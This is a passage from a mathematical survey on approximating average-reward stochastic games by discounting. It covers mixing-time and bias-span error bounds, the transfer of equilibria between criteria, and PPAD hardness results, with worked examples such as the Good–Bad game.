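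Asadi and Chatterjee round the gaps between successive values instead. They first shrink each gap by a factor slightly below one, which increases from the lowest gap to the highest. The resulting bound is $L=f(v)$, where $v$ is the vector of values in the MDP and $f$ is an increasing convex function with $f(x)\le x$. For every state $s$ and every action of player 2,

$$f(v(s))\le f\Big((1-\gamma)r+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')v(s')\Big)\le(1-\gamma)r+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')f(v(s')).$$

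The first inequality holds because player 2 minimises, so no action gives less than $v(s)$. The second holds because $f$ is convex. Together they give $L\le\Psi(L)$, however close the values are to one another.

It follows that approximating the average value is in TFNP, the class of search problems that always have a solution and whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Earlier work had needed an NP oracle to check solutions. The gap problem is to decide whether the value is at least $\alpha+\varepsilon$ or at most $\alpha-\varepsilon$, given that one of the two is true. It is in NP ∩ coNP, which means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. Neither result gives a fast way to find the strategies and bounds. Whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists was still an open problem in November 2026, even for turn-based games with chance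 moves.

The exact problem is to decide whether the average value is at least a given fraction α. Discounting still helps because, as in deterministic games, a value that differs from α must differ by some minimum amount. Here the average value is a root of an integer polynomial of bounded size, so the difference is at least some doubly exponentially small $\eta$. If γ is chosen so that the discounted value is within $\eta/4$ of the average value, then the average value is at least α exactly when the discounted value exceeds $\alpha-\eta/2$.

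Asadi and Chatterjee turn this comparison into a system of polynomial equations and inequalities that has a real solution exactly when the answer is "yes". They obtain the tiny constants by repeatedly squaring 1/2. A second system has a real solution exactly when the answer is "no". The exact problem is therefore in ∃ℝ ∩ co-∃ℝ, where ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to deciding whether such a system has a real solution.

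They also prove that it is at least as hard as PosSLP, the problem of deciding whether a given sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 0 and 1, produces a positive integer. The integer may have exponentially many digits, so computing it directly can take exponential time. The hardness result holds even for games with deterministic transitions, two actions per player and the threshold $\alpha=1/2$.

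## The mixing-time bound and the transfer of equilibria, 2021–2022

A discount factor computed from the size of a game's description has to work for the slowest game of that size, so with chance moves the required horizon can grow exponentially with the number of states. A far shorter horizon is enough if the starting state soon stops affecting which states are likely. Jin and Sidford (2021), in *Towards Tight Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Average-reward MDPs*, proved this for a single decision maker, with an error bound proportional to $(1-\gamma)t_{\text{mix}}$, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the mixing time. They were studying how much data a learner needs, and knew of no earlier work that had used a fixed γ quantitatively for that purpose. In 2022 Jin and colleagues extended the bound to any number of players and showed that approximate equilibria of the discounted game are also approximate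 equilibria of the average-reward game.

### The error for a fixed profile

Fix a stationary profile with transition matrix $P$ and payoff vector $r$, and suppose that $P^t$ converges to the long-run matrix $Q$. The average reward is $g=Qr$, and the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ sum to one, so

$$v_\gamma-g=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,(P^t-Q)\,r .$$

Row $s$ of $P^t-Q$ is the difference between the distribution of the state after $t$ rounds and its long-run limit. Let $d_t$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row. It never exceeds 2, and it is at most 1/2 at $t=t_{\text{mix}}$ because the mixing time is defined using this distance. If no payoff exceeds $B$ in absolute value, the error is at most $(1-\gamma)B\sum_t d_t$.

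The distances shrink geometrically. Because $PQ=QP=Q^2=Q$, all the cross terms collapse in

$$(P^{t_{\text{mix}}}-Q)^k=P^{k\,t_{\text{mix}}}-Q .$$

The largest row sum of a product is at most the product of the largest row sums, so the distance is at most $2^{-k}$ after $k\,t_{\text{mix}}$ rounds, and further rounds cannot increase it. If we split the sum into blocks of $t_{\text{mix}}$ rounds, the distances in the first block add up to at most $2t_{\text{mix}}$. Those in the later blocks add up to at most $t_{\text{mix}}/2$, $t_{\text{mix}}/4$ and so on, for a total of at most $t_{\text{mix}}$. The error is therefore at most $3(1-\gamma)B\,t_{\text{mix}}$.

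Jin and Sidford take payoffs between 0 and 1 and set $B=1$, which wastes a factor of two. Each row of $P^t-Q$ sums to zero, so adding a constant to every payoff leaves $(P^t-Q)r$ unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint of the payoff range brings every payoff to within the half-range $M$ of zero, and hence

$$|v_\gamma(s)-g(s)|\le 3(1-\gamma)\,M\,t_{\text{mix}}\qquad\text{for every state } s.$$

Both payoffs lie in the same interval of width $2M$, so the bound is informative only when the effective horizon exceeds $1.5\,t_{\text{mix}}$ rounds. The bound is proportional to $1-\gamma$, so it shrinks as the horizon grows. The same sum without the discount weights is the bias, which is therefore at most $3M\,t_{\text{mix}}$ in absolute value.

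How much slack does the constant 3 leave? Take a chain of two states that pay 1 and 0, and let play switch between them with a small probability $p$ per round. The distance from the limit after $t$ rounds is $(1-2p)^t$, so the mixing time is about $\ln 2/(2p)$. From the paying state the error is

$$v_\gamma-\frac12=\frac12\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-2p)}\approx\frac{1-\gamma}{4p}\approx0.72\,(1-\gamma)\,t_{\text{mix}}$$

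once $1-\gamma$ is much smaller than $p$. The half-range is 1/2, so the bound is $1.5(1-\gamma)t_{\text{mix}}$, about twice the true error.

Other chains come closer to the bound. Suppose play passes through a line of $L$ states, each with reward 1. From the last state it moves with probability 3/4 to an absorbing state with reward 0, and otherwise returns to the start of the line. The distance from the limit is 2 for the first $L$ rounds and 1/2 for the next $L$, so the mixing time is $L$. Play stays on the line for $4L/3$ rounds on average, so for γ near one the error is about $\frac43(1-\gamma)t_{\text{mix}}$, while the bound is again $1.5(1-\gamma)t_{\text{mix}}$. Therefore no general bound of this form can have a constant below 8/3.

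### From discounted to average-reward equilibria

The mixing time is a maximum over all stationary profiles, so a single γ controls the error for an equilibrium and for every stationary deviation from it. Lemma 19 of Jin and colleagues uses this fact. Suppose that no payoff exceeds 1 in size, and set

$$\gamma=1-\frac{\varepsilon}{9\,t_{\text{mix}}} .$$

Then every $\frac{\varepsilon}{3(1-\gamma)}$-equilibrium of the discounted game is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the average-reward game. Jin and colleagues do not normalise discounted payoffs. Multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ makes the permitted gain from deviating $\varepsilon/3$.

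The proof has three steps. Let $\pi$ be the discounted equilibrium, and let $\sigma$ be the profile after one player has switched to another stationary strategy. With this γ the error bound is $\varepsilon/3$. For the player who switches,

$$g^{\pi}+\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\;\ge\; v_\gamma^{\pi}\;\ge\; v_\gamma^{\sigma}-\frac{\varepsilon}{3}\;\ge\; g^{\sigma}-\frac{2\varepsilon}{3}.$$

The first and third inequalities are the error bound, applied once to each profile, and the second is the equilibrium condition. Together they give $g^\sigma\le g^\pi+\varepsilon$. Only stationary deviations need checking, because against stationary opponents no history-dependent strategy does better than the best stationary one. Jin and Sidford had used the same three steps for one player, with the optimal strategy in place of $\sigma$.

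Keeping the quantities separate gives a more flexible rule. If no player can gain more than $\delta$ in the discounted game, on the normalised scale, then

$$\text{average gain from deviating}\;\le\;\delta+6(1-\gamma)\,M\,t_{\text{mix}} .$$

The factor of 6 comes from applying the error bound twice. An exact discounted equilibrium has $\delta=0$, so it is an average-reward ε-equilibrium when the effective horizon is at least $6M\,t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon$ rounds. The limit argument had shown only that a long enough horizon exists in unichain games.

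In Lemma 19, the discounted solver may contribute up to a third of the error ε and the approximation up to two thirds. On the unnormalised scale, the solver's tolerance is $\varepsilon/(3(1-\gamma)) = 3t_{\text{mix}}$, which does not depend on ε. Solving the average-reward game more accurately therefore requires a longer horizon, but not a smaller error in the total discounted payoff.

Exchanging $g$ and $v_\gamma$ in the three steps gives the reverse result. In an average-reward ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon+6(1-\gamma)M\,t_{\text{mix}}$ in normalised discounted reward by deviating. An exact average-reward equilibrium is therefore nearly an equilibrium of the discounted game when the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is long compared with the mixing time.

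The error bound holds for each starting state, so the transfer works both for the definition of ε-equilibrium that covers every starting state and for the weaker one that Jin and colleagues use, where the starting state is random.

### The Good–Bad game at different horizons

Formulas for the discounted payoffs in the Good–Bad game show how cautious the rule is. Let $q$ be the probability of leaving Good after a round there and $\rho$ a player's payoff in Good. Solving the two value equations gives, for a start in Good,

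$$v_\gamma=\rho\,\frac{\kappa+0.05}{\kappa+0.05+q},\qquad \kappa=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

Starting in Bad multiplies this by $0.05/(\kappa+0.05)$ whatever the players do, so the same action is best from both states. Dropping the common factor $\kappa+0.05$ leaves two comparisons.

| | Restrain | Grab | Restraint is at least as good when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner restrains | $1/(\kappa+0.1)$ | $1.5/(\kappa+0.3)$ | $\kappa\le0.3$, or $\gamma\ge10/13$ |
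| Partner grabs | $1/(\kappa+0.3)$ | $1.5/(\kappa+0.5)$ | $\kappa\le0.1$, or $\gamma\ge10/11$ |

Between the two thresholds, mutual restraint and mutual grabbing are both equilibria, and so is a mixed profile in which each player grabs with probability $1.5-5\kappa$, which is 17/18 at $\gamma=0.9$. At that discount factor, starting in Good, each player gets 0.395 under mutual grabbing, and a player who switches to restraint gets 0.392. Under the average criterion, the same switch raises the player's payoff by 1/60.

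The mixing time is 7 and the half-range 0.75, so at $\gamma=0.9$ the transfer bound is $6\times0.1\times0.75\times7=3.15$. This bound is uninformative because payoffs in this game range only from 0 to 1.5. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, allowing the solver an error of $\varepsilon/3$ gives $1-\gamma=0.01/(9\times0.75\times7)$, or $\gamma\approx0.99979$. The next table compares the original game with the slow version, whose transition probabilities are a hundred times smaller.

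| | Original game | Slow game |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing time | 7 | 710 |
| Horizon beyond which mutual grabbing is no longer an exact discounted equilibrium | 11 | 1,001 |
| Horizon beyond which the transfer bound rules it out | 1,890 | 191,700 |
| Horizon for ε = 0.01, with solver tolerance ε/3 | 4,725 | 479,250 |

The rule adapts to the speed of the game, but the horizon it requires to rule out mutual grabbing is about 170 times longer than necessary in the original game and about 190 times longer in the slow one. This is partly because the rule allows for the worst-case error in both payoffs, in opposite directions. In this game, the errors largely cancel when one compares two strategies from the same starting state.

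Solving the game at a moderate γ and then testing the result takes less computation. Once a stationary profile is fixed, finding each player's best average reply is a one-player problem, so the true average gain from deviating can be computed without using the mixing time. At $\gamma=0.95$ an exact solver of the Good–Bad game can return only mutual restraint, and the test gives a gain of zero. The transfer bound is still useful for guaranteeing in advance that a given γ will work.

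Neither the bound nor the test guarantees that a profile is close to an exact equilibrium. For $\varepsilon=0.06$, the rule gives a horizon of 787.5 rounds and a solver tolerance of 0.02. Mutual grabbing passes the test because a player who deviates gains only 0.017 in the discounted game. Yet its average payoff is 0.15, compared with 0.5 in the only exact stationary equilibrium.

A smaller ε does not always remove the problem. If the bonus for grabbing rises from 0.5 to 0.66, restraint is still dominant under the average criterion, and mutual restraint still yields 0.5. Mutual grabbing now yields 0.166, but a player who switches to restraint gains less than 0.001. Mutual grabbing is also an exact discounted equilibrium at every horizon up to 331 rounds, so a solver using $\gamma=0.99$ could return it, and a test with $\varepsilon=0.001$ would accept it. An ε-equilibrium limits what each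 player can gain by deviating alone, but the loss here comes from both players grabbing at once.

### What a finite mixing time excludes

Jin and colleagues state Lemma 19 for "multi-chain mixing" games, in which the long-run distribution may depend on the starting state. Despite the name, the lemma covers few games with several recurrent sets, because $t_{\text{mix}}$ has to be finite over all randomised stationary profiles.

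Like the stay-or-leave problem, the Big Match fails this condition. If player 1 stops with probability $x$ in each round and player 2 always plays Right, play takes about $(\ln 4)/x$ rounds to mix, which grows without limit as $x$ tends to zero.

If $t_{\text{mix}}$ is finite, *every stationary profile must have the same number of recurrent sets*. In that case $P^t$ converges to $Q$ at the same geometric rate for all profiles, and because each $P^t$ varies continuously with the profile, so does $Q$. The diagonal entries of $Q$ for the states in a recurrent set are their long-run shares within that set, which add up to one, and the entries for transient states are zero. The sum of the diagonal is therefore the number of recurrent sets. This sum is a whole number and varies continuously over a connected set of profiles, so it cannot change.

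The Big Match fails the condition because it has three recurrent sets if player 1 never stops and two otherwise. The wait-or-act game, whose error shrinks only as $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, fails in the same way, as does the staircase, where resting at the bottom for ever creates an extra recurrent set. Two separate copies of the Good–Bad game satisfy the condition. So does the lottery built from prime numbers, in which play reaches an absorbing state after one round whatever the player chooses. The lottery's mixing time is 1, which explains why a short horizon is enough for an approximately optimal choice.

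Jin and Sidford need the mixing condition only for pure strategies, because with one player some pure strategy is optimal and their solver returns a pure one. In the stay-or-leave problem, always staying and always leaving both mix within one round, so the mixing time over pure strategies is 1, although there is no finite mixing time over randomised ones. A solver that returns only pure strategies cannot make the serious mistake of leaving with a tiny probability. In games with several players, though, an equilibrium may require randomisation.

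For unichain games, checking pure profiles is still enough to determine whether $t_{\text{mix}}$ is finite. If a randomised profile had two recurrent sets, picking one of its action profiles in each state would give a pure profile with at least two. Similarly, if a randomised profile were periodic, a pure profile picked this way would be too. So if every pure profile has a single, aperiodic recurrent set, every randomised profile does too, and continuity gives a common bound on their mixing times.

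A rough bound on the mixing time is often easy to find. Suppose that, from every state and under every action profile, play moves to some particular state with probability at least $c$. Then the distance after $t$ rounds is at most $2(1-c)^t$. In each round of the Good–Bad game, play moves to Bad or stays there with probability at least 0.05, so the mixing time is at most 28, which is four times the true value.

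Periodic chains are excluded for a less serious reason. Vrieze's back-and-forth chain never mixes, yet its normalised discounted value from the state paying 1 is $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, which is close to the average of 0. The remedy is to imagine a lazy version of the game, in which the state stays where it is with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise moves as before. Laziness does not change the average reward of any stationary profile. Moreover, the lazy game with discount factor $2\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ has exactly the same normalised payoffs as the original game with discount factor γ. Applying the error bound to the lazy game therefore gives

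$$|v_\gamma-g|\le3\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1+\gamma}\,M\,t_{\text{lazy}}$$

for the original one, where $t_{\text{lazy}}$ is the mixing time of the lazy game. For the back-and-forth chain $t_{\text{lazy}}=1$ and $M=1$, so the bound is three times the true error. Error bounds based on the span deal with periodic chains directly.

The three-step proof also extends to players who guard against the worst case, as in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*. If two functions differ by at most $e$ everywhere, their minima also differ by at most $e$. An error bound that holds for every transition rule a player considers possible therefore holds for the worst-case payoffs too. Without such a bound, the robust game may have no stationary equilibrium, as the same paper shows with a three-state example.

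### Polynomial horizons and PPAD

Jin and colleagues used the transfer to classify how hard it is to find average-reward equilibria. The relevant complexity class, PPAD, contains search problems that reduce to finding an end of a path in an enormous graph. Each vertex has at most one incoming and one outgoing edge, and two small circuits compute its neighbours. The task is to find another end when given one. Another end must exist, but the path to it can be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game is PPAD-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in the class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for such problems.

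For discounted games, Jin and colleagues proved that finding a stationary ε-equilibrium is in PPAD if the effective horizon and $1/\varepsilon$ are at most polynomial in the total number of actions. One of their two proofs compares each action with the current profile. Let $A_{i,s}(a)$ be the amount player $i$ would gain by playing $a$ once in state $s$ and then returning to the profile, or zero if this is a loss. The map

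$$\pi_{i,s}(a)\;\longmapsto\;\frac{\pi_{i,s}(a)+A_{i,s}(a)}{1+\sum_{a'}A_{i,s}(a')}$$

shifts probability towards actions with a gain. Its fixed points are exactly the equilibria, and finding an approximate fixed point of a map that is not too steep is a PPAD problem. If no single switch gains more than $(1-\gamma)\delta$ on the normalised scale, no strategy gains more than $\delta$, since the gains from separate rounds add up with weights $\gamma^t$. The horizon has to be polynomial because the map gets steeper as γ approaches one.

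Their other proof uses a property they call pseudo-linearity. When a player changes strategy in only one state, the payoff changes monotonically, at a rate within a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ of a straight line. Deng and others had already published a proof of membership in PPAD, but Jin and colleagues could not verify one of its steps. Hansen and Nie (2025), in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*, credit both groups with the result.

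Lemma 19 extends PPAD membership to the average-reward case. The horizon is $9t_{\text{mix}}/\varepsilon$, so finding an average-reward ε-equilibrium is also in PPAD when $t_{\text{mix}}$ and $1/\varepsilon$ are polynomial in the size of the game's description. The condition on $t_{\text{mix}}$ is restrictive because transition probabilities with many digits, or a long sequence of unlikely transitions, can make the mixing time exponential in that size.

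The same reduction gives a fast algorithm for zero-sum games, because the standard methods for these games need a number of steps roughly proportional to the horizon. If the mixing time is polynomial, the algorithm finds near-optimal average-reward strategies in polynomial time, even when players move simultaneously.

### Why fast mixing does not make equilibria easy to find

With general payoffs, average-reward equilibria are PPAD-hard to compute even at the shortest possible mixing time. A game with a single state mixes in one round, and its stationary equilibria under either the average-reward or the discounted criterion are the equilibria of the one-round game, which are PPAD-hard to compute. The problem is also in PPAD for games with polynomial mixing times, so it is PPAD-complete for them.

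Jin and colleagues proved that discounted games are PPAD-hard for every fixed γ from 1/2 upwards, even when only one player acts in each state, although a single-state game of this kind is trivial. In their construction, each player controls one state, and the probability of a player's first action represents a number in a circuit. To make an output equal an input, they add a third player who can move play to either the input's state or the output's state and prefers the one with the larger probability. A move to the input's state hurts the output player, who then raises the output probability until the two are equal. Long paths of dummy states keep such components from affecting each other, because discounting makes distant payoffs negligible.

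That construction needs many players. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, independently proved hardness with two players at $\gamma=1/2$. Hansen and Nie simplified the proof and showed that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, finding an ε-equilibrium from every starting state is PPAD-hard for any ε below about 0.0006. They also showed that finding an exact equilibrium is in PPAD when there are two players who take turns. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium can involve irrational probabilities, and with four, finding a stationary equilibrium exactly is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number.

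Jin and colleagues extend their results for discounted games to undiscounted games in which players care about their total payoff, but this extension does not cover the average reward. In their undiscounted game, play moves with probability $1-\gamma$ in each round to a state where payoffs are 0 forever, so every strategy profile would have an average payoff of 0.

Restarting the game instead of ending it solves the problem. Suppose that in each round play continues as usual with probability γ and otherwise jumps to a fresh starting state drawn from a distribution $\mu$. The transition matrix becomes $\gamma P+(1-\gamma)\mathbf 1\mu^{\mathsf T}$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, and its long-run distribution is

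$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu^{\mathsf T}(I-\gamma P)^{-1}.$$

Multiplying the long-run distribution by $r$ gives exactly the normalised discounted payoff of the original game from a start drawn from $\mu$, so the two games have the same ε-equilibria in stationary strategies. After $t$ rounds, the state distribution is within $2\gamma^t$ of the long-run distribution, so at $\gamma=1/2$ the new game mixes within two rounds. The new game is also turn-based if the original is, so turn-based average-reward games with a mixing time of 2 are as hard as turn-based discounted games with random starts. Jin and Sidford used restarts of this kind to build one-player problems that require many samples.

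The unconditional hardness results for a constant ε require the equilibrium condition to hold from every starting state. For a random starting state, Daskalakis and colleagues had to assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which states that satisfying all but a small constant fraction of the gates in a certain kind of circuit is already PPAD-hard. OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in a September 2026 preprint. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) cites the preprint, while *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) keeps the conjecture as a hypothesis. If the conjecture holds, the problem is PPAD-hard at a constant ε for random starting states too, and restarts extend this result to the average reward. Without it, the known hardness results for random starting states concern errors that shrink polynomially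 as the game grows.

Choosing a better γ does not remove this obstacle, because the discounted problem is hard even when the effective horizon is two rounds. A general-purpose solver can still do well on particular games, but no solver can find stationary equilibria of all discounted games in polynomial time unless every PPAD problem can also be solved in polynomial time.

Discounted equilibria are easier to compute when strategies can depend on the round number. In turn-based games with a polynomial horizon, Jin and colleagues compute an equilibrium in such strategies by working backwards from a distant final round. This does not help under the average reward. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that an algorithm can specify such strategies only for some number of rounds, after which it uses an arbitrary fixed rule. The rounds played under that rule are negligible with discounting, but they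 alone determine the long-run average. Repeating the computed rounds forever would make the average depend on the computed strategies, but a player might then deviate to start the next repetition in a better state. The mixing time does not limit the gain from doing this, because it describes only stationary profiles.

### Does the transfer cover correlated equilibria?

Correlated play is the other common way to avoid the computational hardness of Nash equilibrium. In a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, a device draws an action profile in each round from a distribution that depends only on the current state, and tells each player their own action. These distributions form an equilibrium if no player gains by ignoring the device throughout and choosing their own actions while the others follow it. Linear programming finds such equilibria quickly in one-round games.

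Jin and colleagues state Lemma 19 for players who randomise independently, but the three steps do not require independence. The states form a Markov chain when all players obey the device, and also when one player makes a stationary deviation, even if the other players' actions remain correlated. The error bound applies to both chains. However, $t_{\text{mix}}$ must be redefined as a maximum over all rules that assign a joint distribution of actions to each state. In unichain games this maximum is finite whenever every pure profile mixes, by the same argument as for independent randomisation, though it may be larger than the original mixing time.

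The proof also works for ordinary correlated equilibria, in which a player sees each recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. A deviating player faces a one-player problem whose state combines the game's state and the current recommendation. This problem has an optimal fixed rule for replacing recommendations, which again produces a stationary joint distribution of actions in each state.

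However, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are no easier to find. When players take turns, only one player acts in each state, so correlation has no effect and the hardness results for Nash equilibrium apply directly. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, showed that the problem is hard even without turn-taking. Finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete in two-player games where one player alone controls the transitions, both affect the payoffs, and each has two actions. This holds for any fixed γ from 1/16 upwards. Restarts do not depend on anyone's actions, so adding them preserves this structure, and the hardness extends to average-reward games.

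Efficient methods exist for nonstationary correlated strategies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes those that depend on the history of play from those that depend on the state and the round number. Both kinds have the same problem as time-dependent Nash equilibria, because a solution computed for finitely many discounted rounds need not determine the long-run average.

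Farina and colleagues describe a more promising alternative for games with a single controller. Before play begins, the device draws a stationary strategy for each player, who then follows it forever. No-regret learning, in which players adjust their strategies until none would have done better with one fixed strategy, finds such an equilibrium efficiently. The method works because only the controller's strategy affects how often play visits each state.

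This kind of equilibrium transfers to the average reward with the original mixing time. For each possible draw, the players use independent stationary strategies, so the error bound applies, and averaging over draws preserves it. The guarantee covers only deviations to a stationary strategy chosen in advance. A player who watches the others could gradually work out which strategies the device had drawn and respond to them, and the rounds spent working this out would not affect that player's long-run average reward.

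## Replacing mixing time by span or diameter, 2020–2026

The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ gives a safe horizon whenever it is finite, but that horizon is often much too long, and the mixing time can be infinite in games where discounting works well. It does not depend on the payoffs, and it is set by the slowest stationary profile, even if no sensible player would use that profile. From 2020, researchers studying problems with a single decision maker replaced the mixing time with the span of the bias, which is the difference in total payoff between the best and worst starting states. The span also works in games if it is bounded for every strategy the opponents might use, and the diameter can provide that bound.

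### Where mixing time and error part company

Vrieze's back-and-forth chain, a two-state cycle, has an infinite mixing time but a small discounting error. If its states pay 1 and 0, the error from the paying state is only

$$\frac1{1+\gamma}-\frac12=\frac{1-\gamma}{2(1+\gamma)},$$

which is 0.0025 at $\gamma=0.99$.

This cycle can arise in equilibrium. In a tug-of-war game, state X pays 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, and state Y does the reverse. Either player may pull in any round, and play switches state if at least one of them does. In one equilibrium, each player pulls when the other is earning and rests otherwise, so play alternates. Making the game lazy removes the periodicity, but the mixing time is still infinite because play can stay in its starting state arbitrarily long if both players nearly always rest.

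Conversely, a chain can mix quickly and still take a very long time to reach some of its states. Suppose there are $n$ states in a row, and in each round play moves up one state with probability 1/2 (or stays put if it is already in the last state) and otherwise returns to the first. After one return, the distribution of play no longer depends on the starting state. The probability of no return in $t$ rounds is $2^{-t}$, so the mixing time is at most 2. Reaching the last state from the first takes $n-1$ consecutive moves up, which needs $2^n-2$ rounds on average, or about 2.1 million rounds with 21 states. This long wait hardly affects the average reward, because play spends less than one round in a million in the last state.

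In *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs*, Zurek and Chen (2023) credit Wang, Wang and Yang with showing that the diameter can be arbitrarily larger than the mixing time, and vice versa. The span is small in both of the examples that show this.

### The error of a fixed profile

For a fixed stationary profile, the average reward $g$ and the bias $h$ satisfy

$$g+h=r+Ph .$$

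The head start from a state is this round's surplus over the average plus the expected head start from the next state. Substituting $r=g+h-Ph$ into the discounted sum makes most of the terms collapse. Since $Pg=g$, what remains is

$$v_\gamma-g=(1-\gamma)(h-w),\qquad w=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}P^th .$$

The weights in $w$ add up to one, so each entry of $w$ is a weighted average of biases and lies between the smallest and largest bias. The error is therefore at most $1-\gamma$ times the span of $h$ from every starting state, even if the chain does not mix.

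In the two-state cycle, the biases differ by 1/2, so the span bound is $(1-\gamma)/2$, about twice the true error when $\gamma$ is near one. When both players restrain in the Good–Bad game, the span is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the span bound is 0.1, the mixing-time bound is 0.158, and the true error is 0.046.

A short mixing time always implies a small span. Start a unichain game from two different states and compare the expected payoffs round by round. They differ by at most $M$ times the distance between the two state distributions, where $M$ is the half-range. This distance is at most 2 for the first $t_{\text{mix}}$ rounds, at most 1 for the next $t_{\text{mix}}$, and halves again in each later block. Adding up the differences gives

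$$\text{span of }h\le 4M\,t_{\text{mix}} .$$

The span bound is thus never more than a third larger than the mixing-time bound of $3(1-\gamma)Mt_{\text{mix}}$, and it can be far smaller.

### Only the optimal bias matters

The bound for a fixed profile is not enough to choose γ, because a bad strategy can have a very large span. Suppose a single player can stay or move in each of two states, with reward 1 in X and 0 in Y. The strategy of moving with probability 0.001 in both states has a span of 500, while the best strategy, going to X and staying there, has a span of 1.

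Wei and colleagues showed in 2020 that the error in the optimal value depends only on the optimal strategy's span. Assume that the best average reward $g^*$ is the same from every starting state, and let $h^*$ solve the optimality equation, which is $g+h=r+Ph$ with a maximum over the player's actions on the right. Let $H$ be the span of $h^*$. Under any strategy, the payoff in a round is at most $g^*$ plus the bias of the current state minus the expected bias of the next. Discounting and adding these inequalities, as before, shows that no strategy earns more than $g^*+(1-\gamma)H$. A strategy that attains the maximum in every state turns the inequalities into equalities and earns at least $g^*-(1-\gamma)H$. Hence the optimal discounted value $v^*_\gamma$ satisfies

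$$|v^*_\gamma(s)-g^*|\le(1-\gamma)H\qquad\text{for every state }s.$$

This explains why the 21-state staircase needs such a long horizon. When the player starts at the bottom, lost payoff contributes about 2.1 million to $H$ and attempts contribute 1.05 million, so $H$ is about 3.15 million. For an error of 0.01, the bound gives a horizon of 315 million rounds, which matches what the staircase needs.

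Zurek and Chen work with weakly communicating MDPs, in which some states may be transient under every strategy and the player can get from any of the remaining states to any other. The best average is then the same from every start, and $H$ is finite. For payoffs between 0 and 1 they prove

$$H\le 8\,\tau^*,$$

where $\tau^*$ is the shortest mixing time of any pure strategy that attains the maximum in the optimality equation and has a unique long-run distribution. Other strategies may mix slowly or never. The halving argument above, applied to such an optimal strategy with $M=1/2$, lowers the constant from 8 to 2.

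### From a near-optimal discounted strategy to a good average

A solver returns a strategy that is nearly optimal under discounting, and this strategy may have a huge span of its own. Comparing its discounted and average payoffs directly could therefore fail. An identity that Vrieze used for zero-sum games avoids the comparison. For a stationary strategy $\pi$ with long-run matrix $Q$,

$$g^\pi=Q\,v_\gamma^\pi ,$$

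so the average reward is a long-run average of the strategy's own discounted payoffs. If $\pi$ is within $\delta$ of the optimal discounted value from every starting state, then

$$g^\pi=Qv_\gamma^\pi\ \ge\ Qv_\gamma^*-\delta\ \ge\ g^*-(1-\gamma)H-\delta .$$

The loss in average reward is at most $\delta+(1-\gamma)H$. Zurek and Chen credit Wang, Wang and Yang (2022) with the reduction that uses $\gamma=1-\varepsilon/H$ and needs no mixing assumption. The solver must find a strategy whose total discounted payoff is within $H$ of the optimum. On the normalised scale this tolerance is $\delta=\varepsilon$, so the average loss is at most $2\varepsilon$.

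The factor multiplying $H$ cannot be smaller than one. Suppose a player can stay at home for a payoff of 0.905 per round, or travel for ten rounds with payoff 0 to a state that gives a payoff of 1 in every round thereafter. The best average is 1 from every state, and $H=10$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the journey is worth $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$, so the player stays at home and loses 0.095 per round, close to the bound of 0.1.

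The strategy must be near-optimal from every starting state. For example, with X and Y as before, a player could leave X with probability 0.0001 and never leave Y. At $\gamma=0.99$ this strategy earns 0.990 from X, within 0.01 of the optimum, but its average is 0. The flaw shows up only from Y, where the strategy earns 0 and the optimum is 0.99. In the stay-or-leave problem, checking every starting state would not catch the mistake, because after leaving there is no better strategy to compare with. That problem violates the other assumption because its best average is 5 from the first state and 2 from the second.

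### The best-response form for games

To apply this to a game, fix a stationary profile $\pi$ and consider one player $i$. The other players' strategies turn the game into an MDP for player $i$. Let $H_i$ be the span of the optimal bias in that MDP. If player $i$ can gain at most $\delta$ in normalised discounted payoff from any starting state, and the player's best average reply earns the same from every start, then

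$$\max_{\sigma_i}\,g_i^{(\sigma_i,\pi_{-i})}-g_i^{\pi}\ \le\ \delta+(1-\gamma)H_i .$$

This is a derivation from the one-player argument. Zurek and Chen's own theorems concern a single decision maker.

The corresponding mixing-time bound is $\delta+6(1-\gamma)Mt_{\text{mix}}$. Jin and colleagues prove it in Lemma 19 by adding the discounting error twice, once for the equilibrium and once for the deviation. The best-response form includes this error only once. Since $H_i$ is at most $4Mt_{\text{mix}}$ in a unichain game, the factor falls from 6 to 4 even if only the mixing time is known.

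Lemma 19 works for each starting state separately, so it also covers equilibria for a random start. But the best-response form combines the discounted payoffs from all the states that play visits in the long run, so a solver that controls only the gain from a uniformly random start has to divide its tolerance by the number of states.

In the Good–Bad game, play returns from Bad to Good with probability 0.05 whatever the players do, so the optimality equation for Bad reduces to $g^*=0.05H$, where $H$ is the span and $g^*$ is the best reply's average reward. Since $g^*$ is never more than 1/2, $H$ is at most 10 and the discounting error is at most $10(1-\gamma)$, compared with a bound of $31.5(1-\gamma)$ from the mixing time. If the partner always grabs, the best reply averages 1/6 and $H$ is 10/3.

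| Effective horizon | Original game | Slow game |
|---|---|---|
| For ε = 0.01 with solver tolerance ε/3, from the mixing time | 4,725 | 479,250 |
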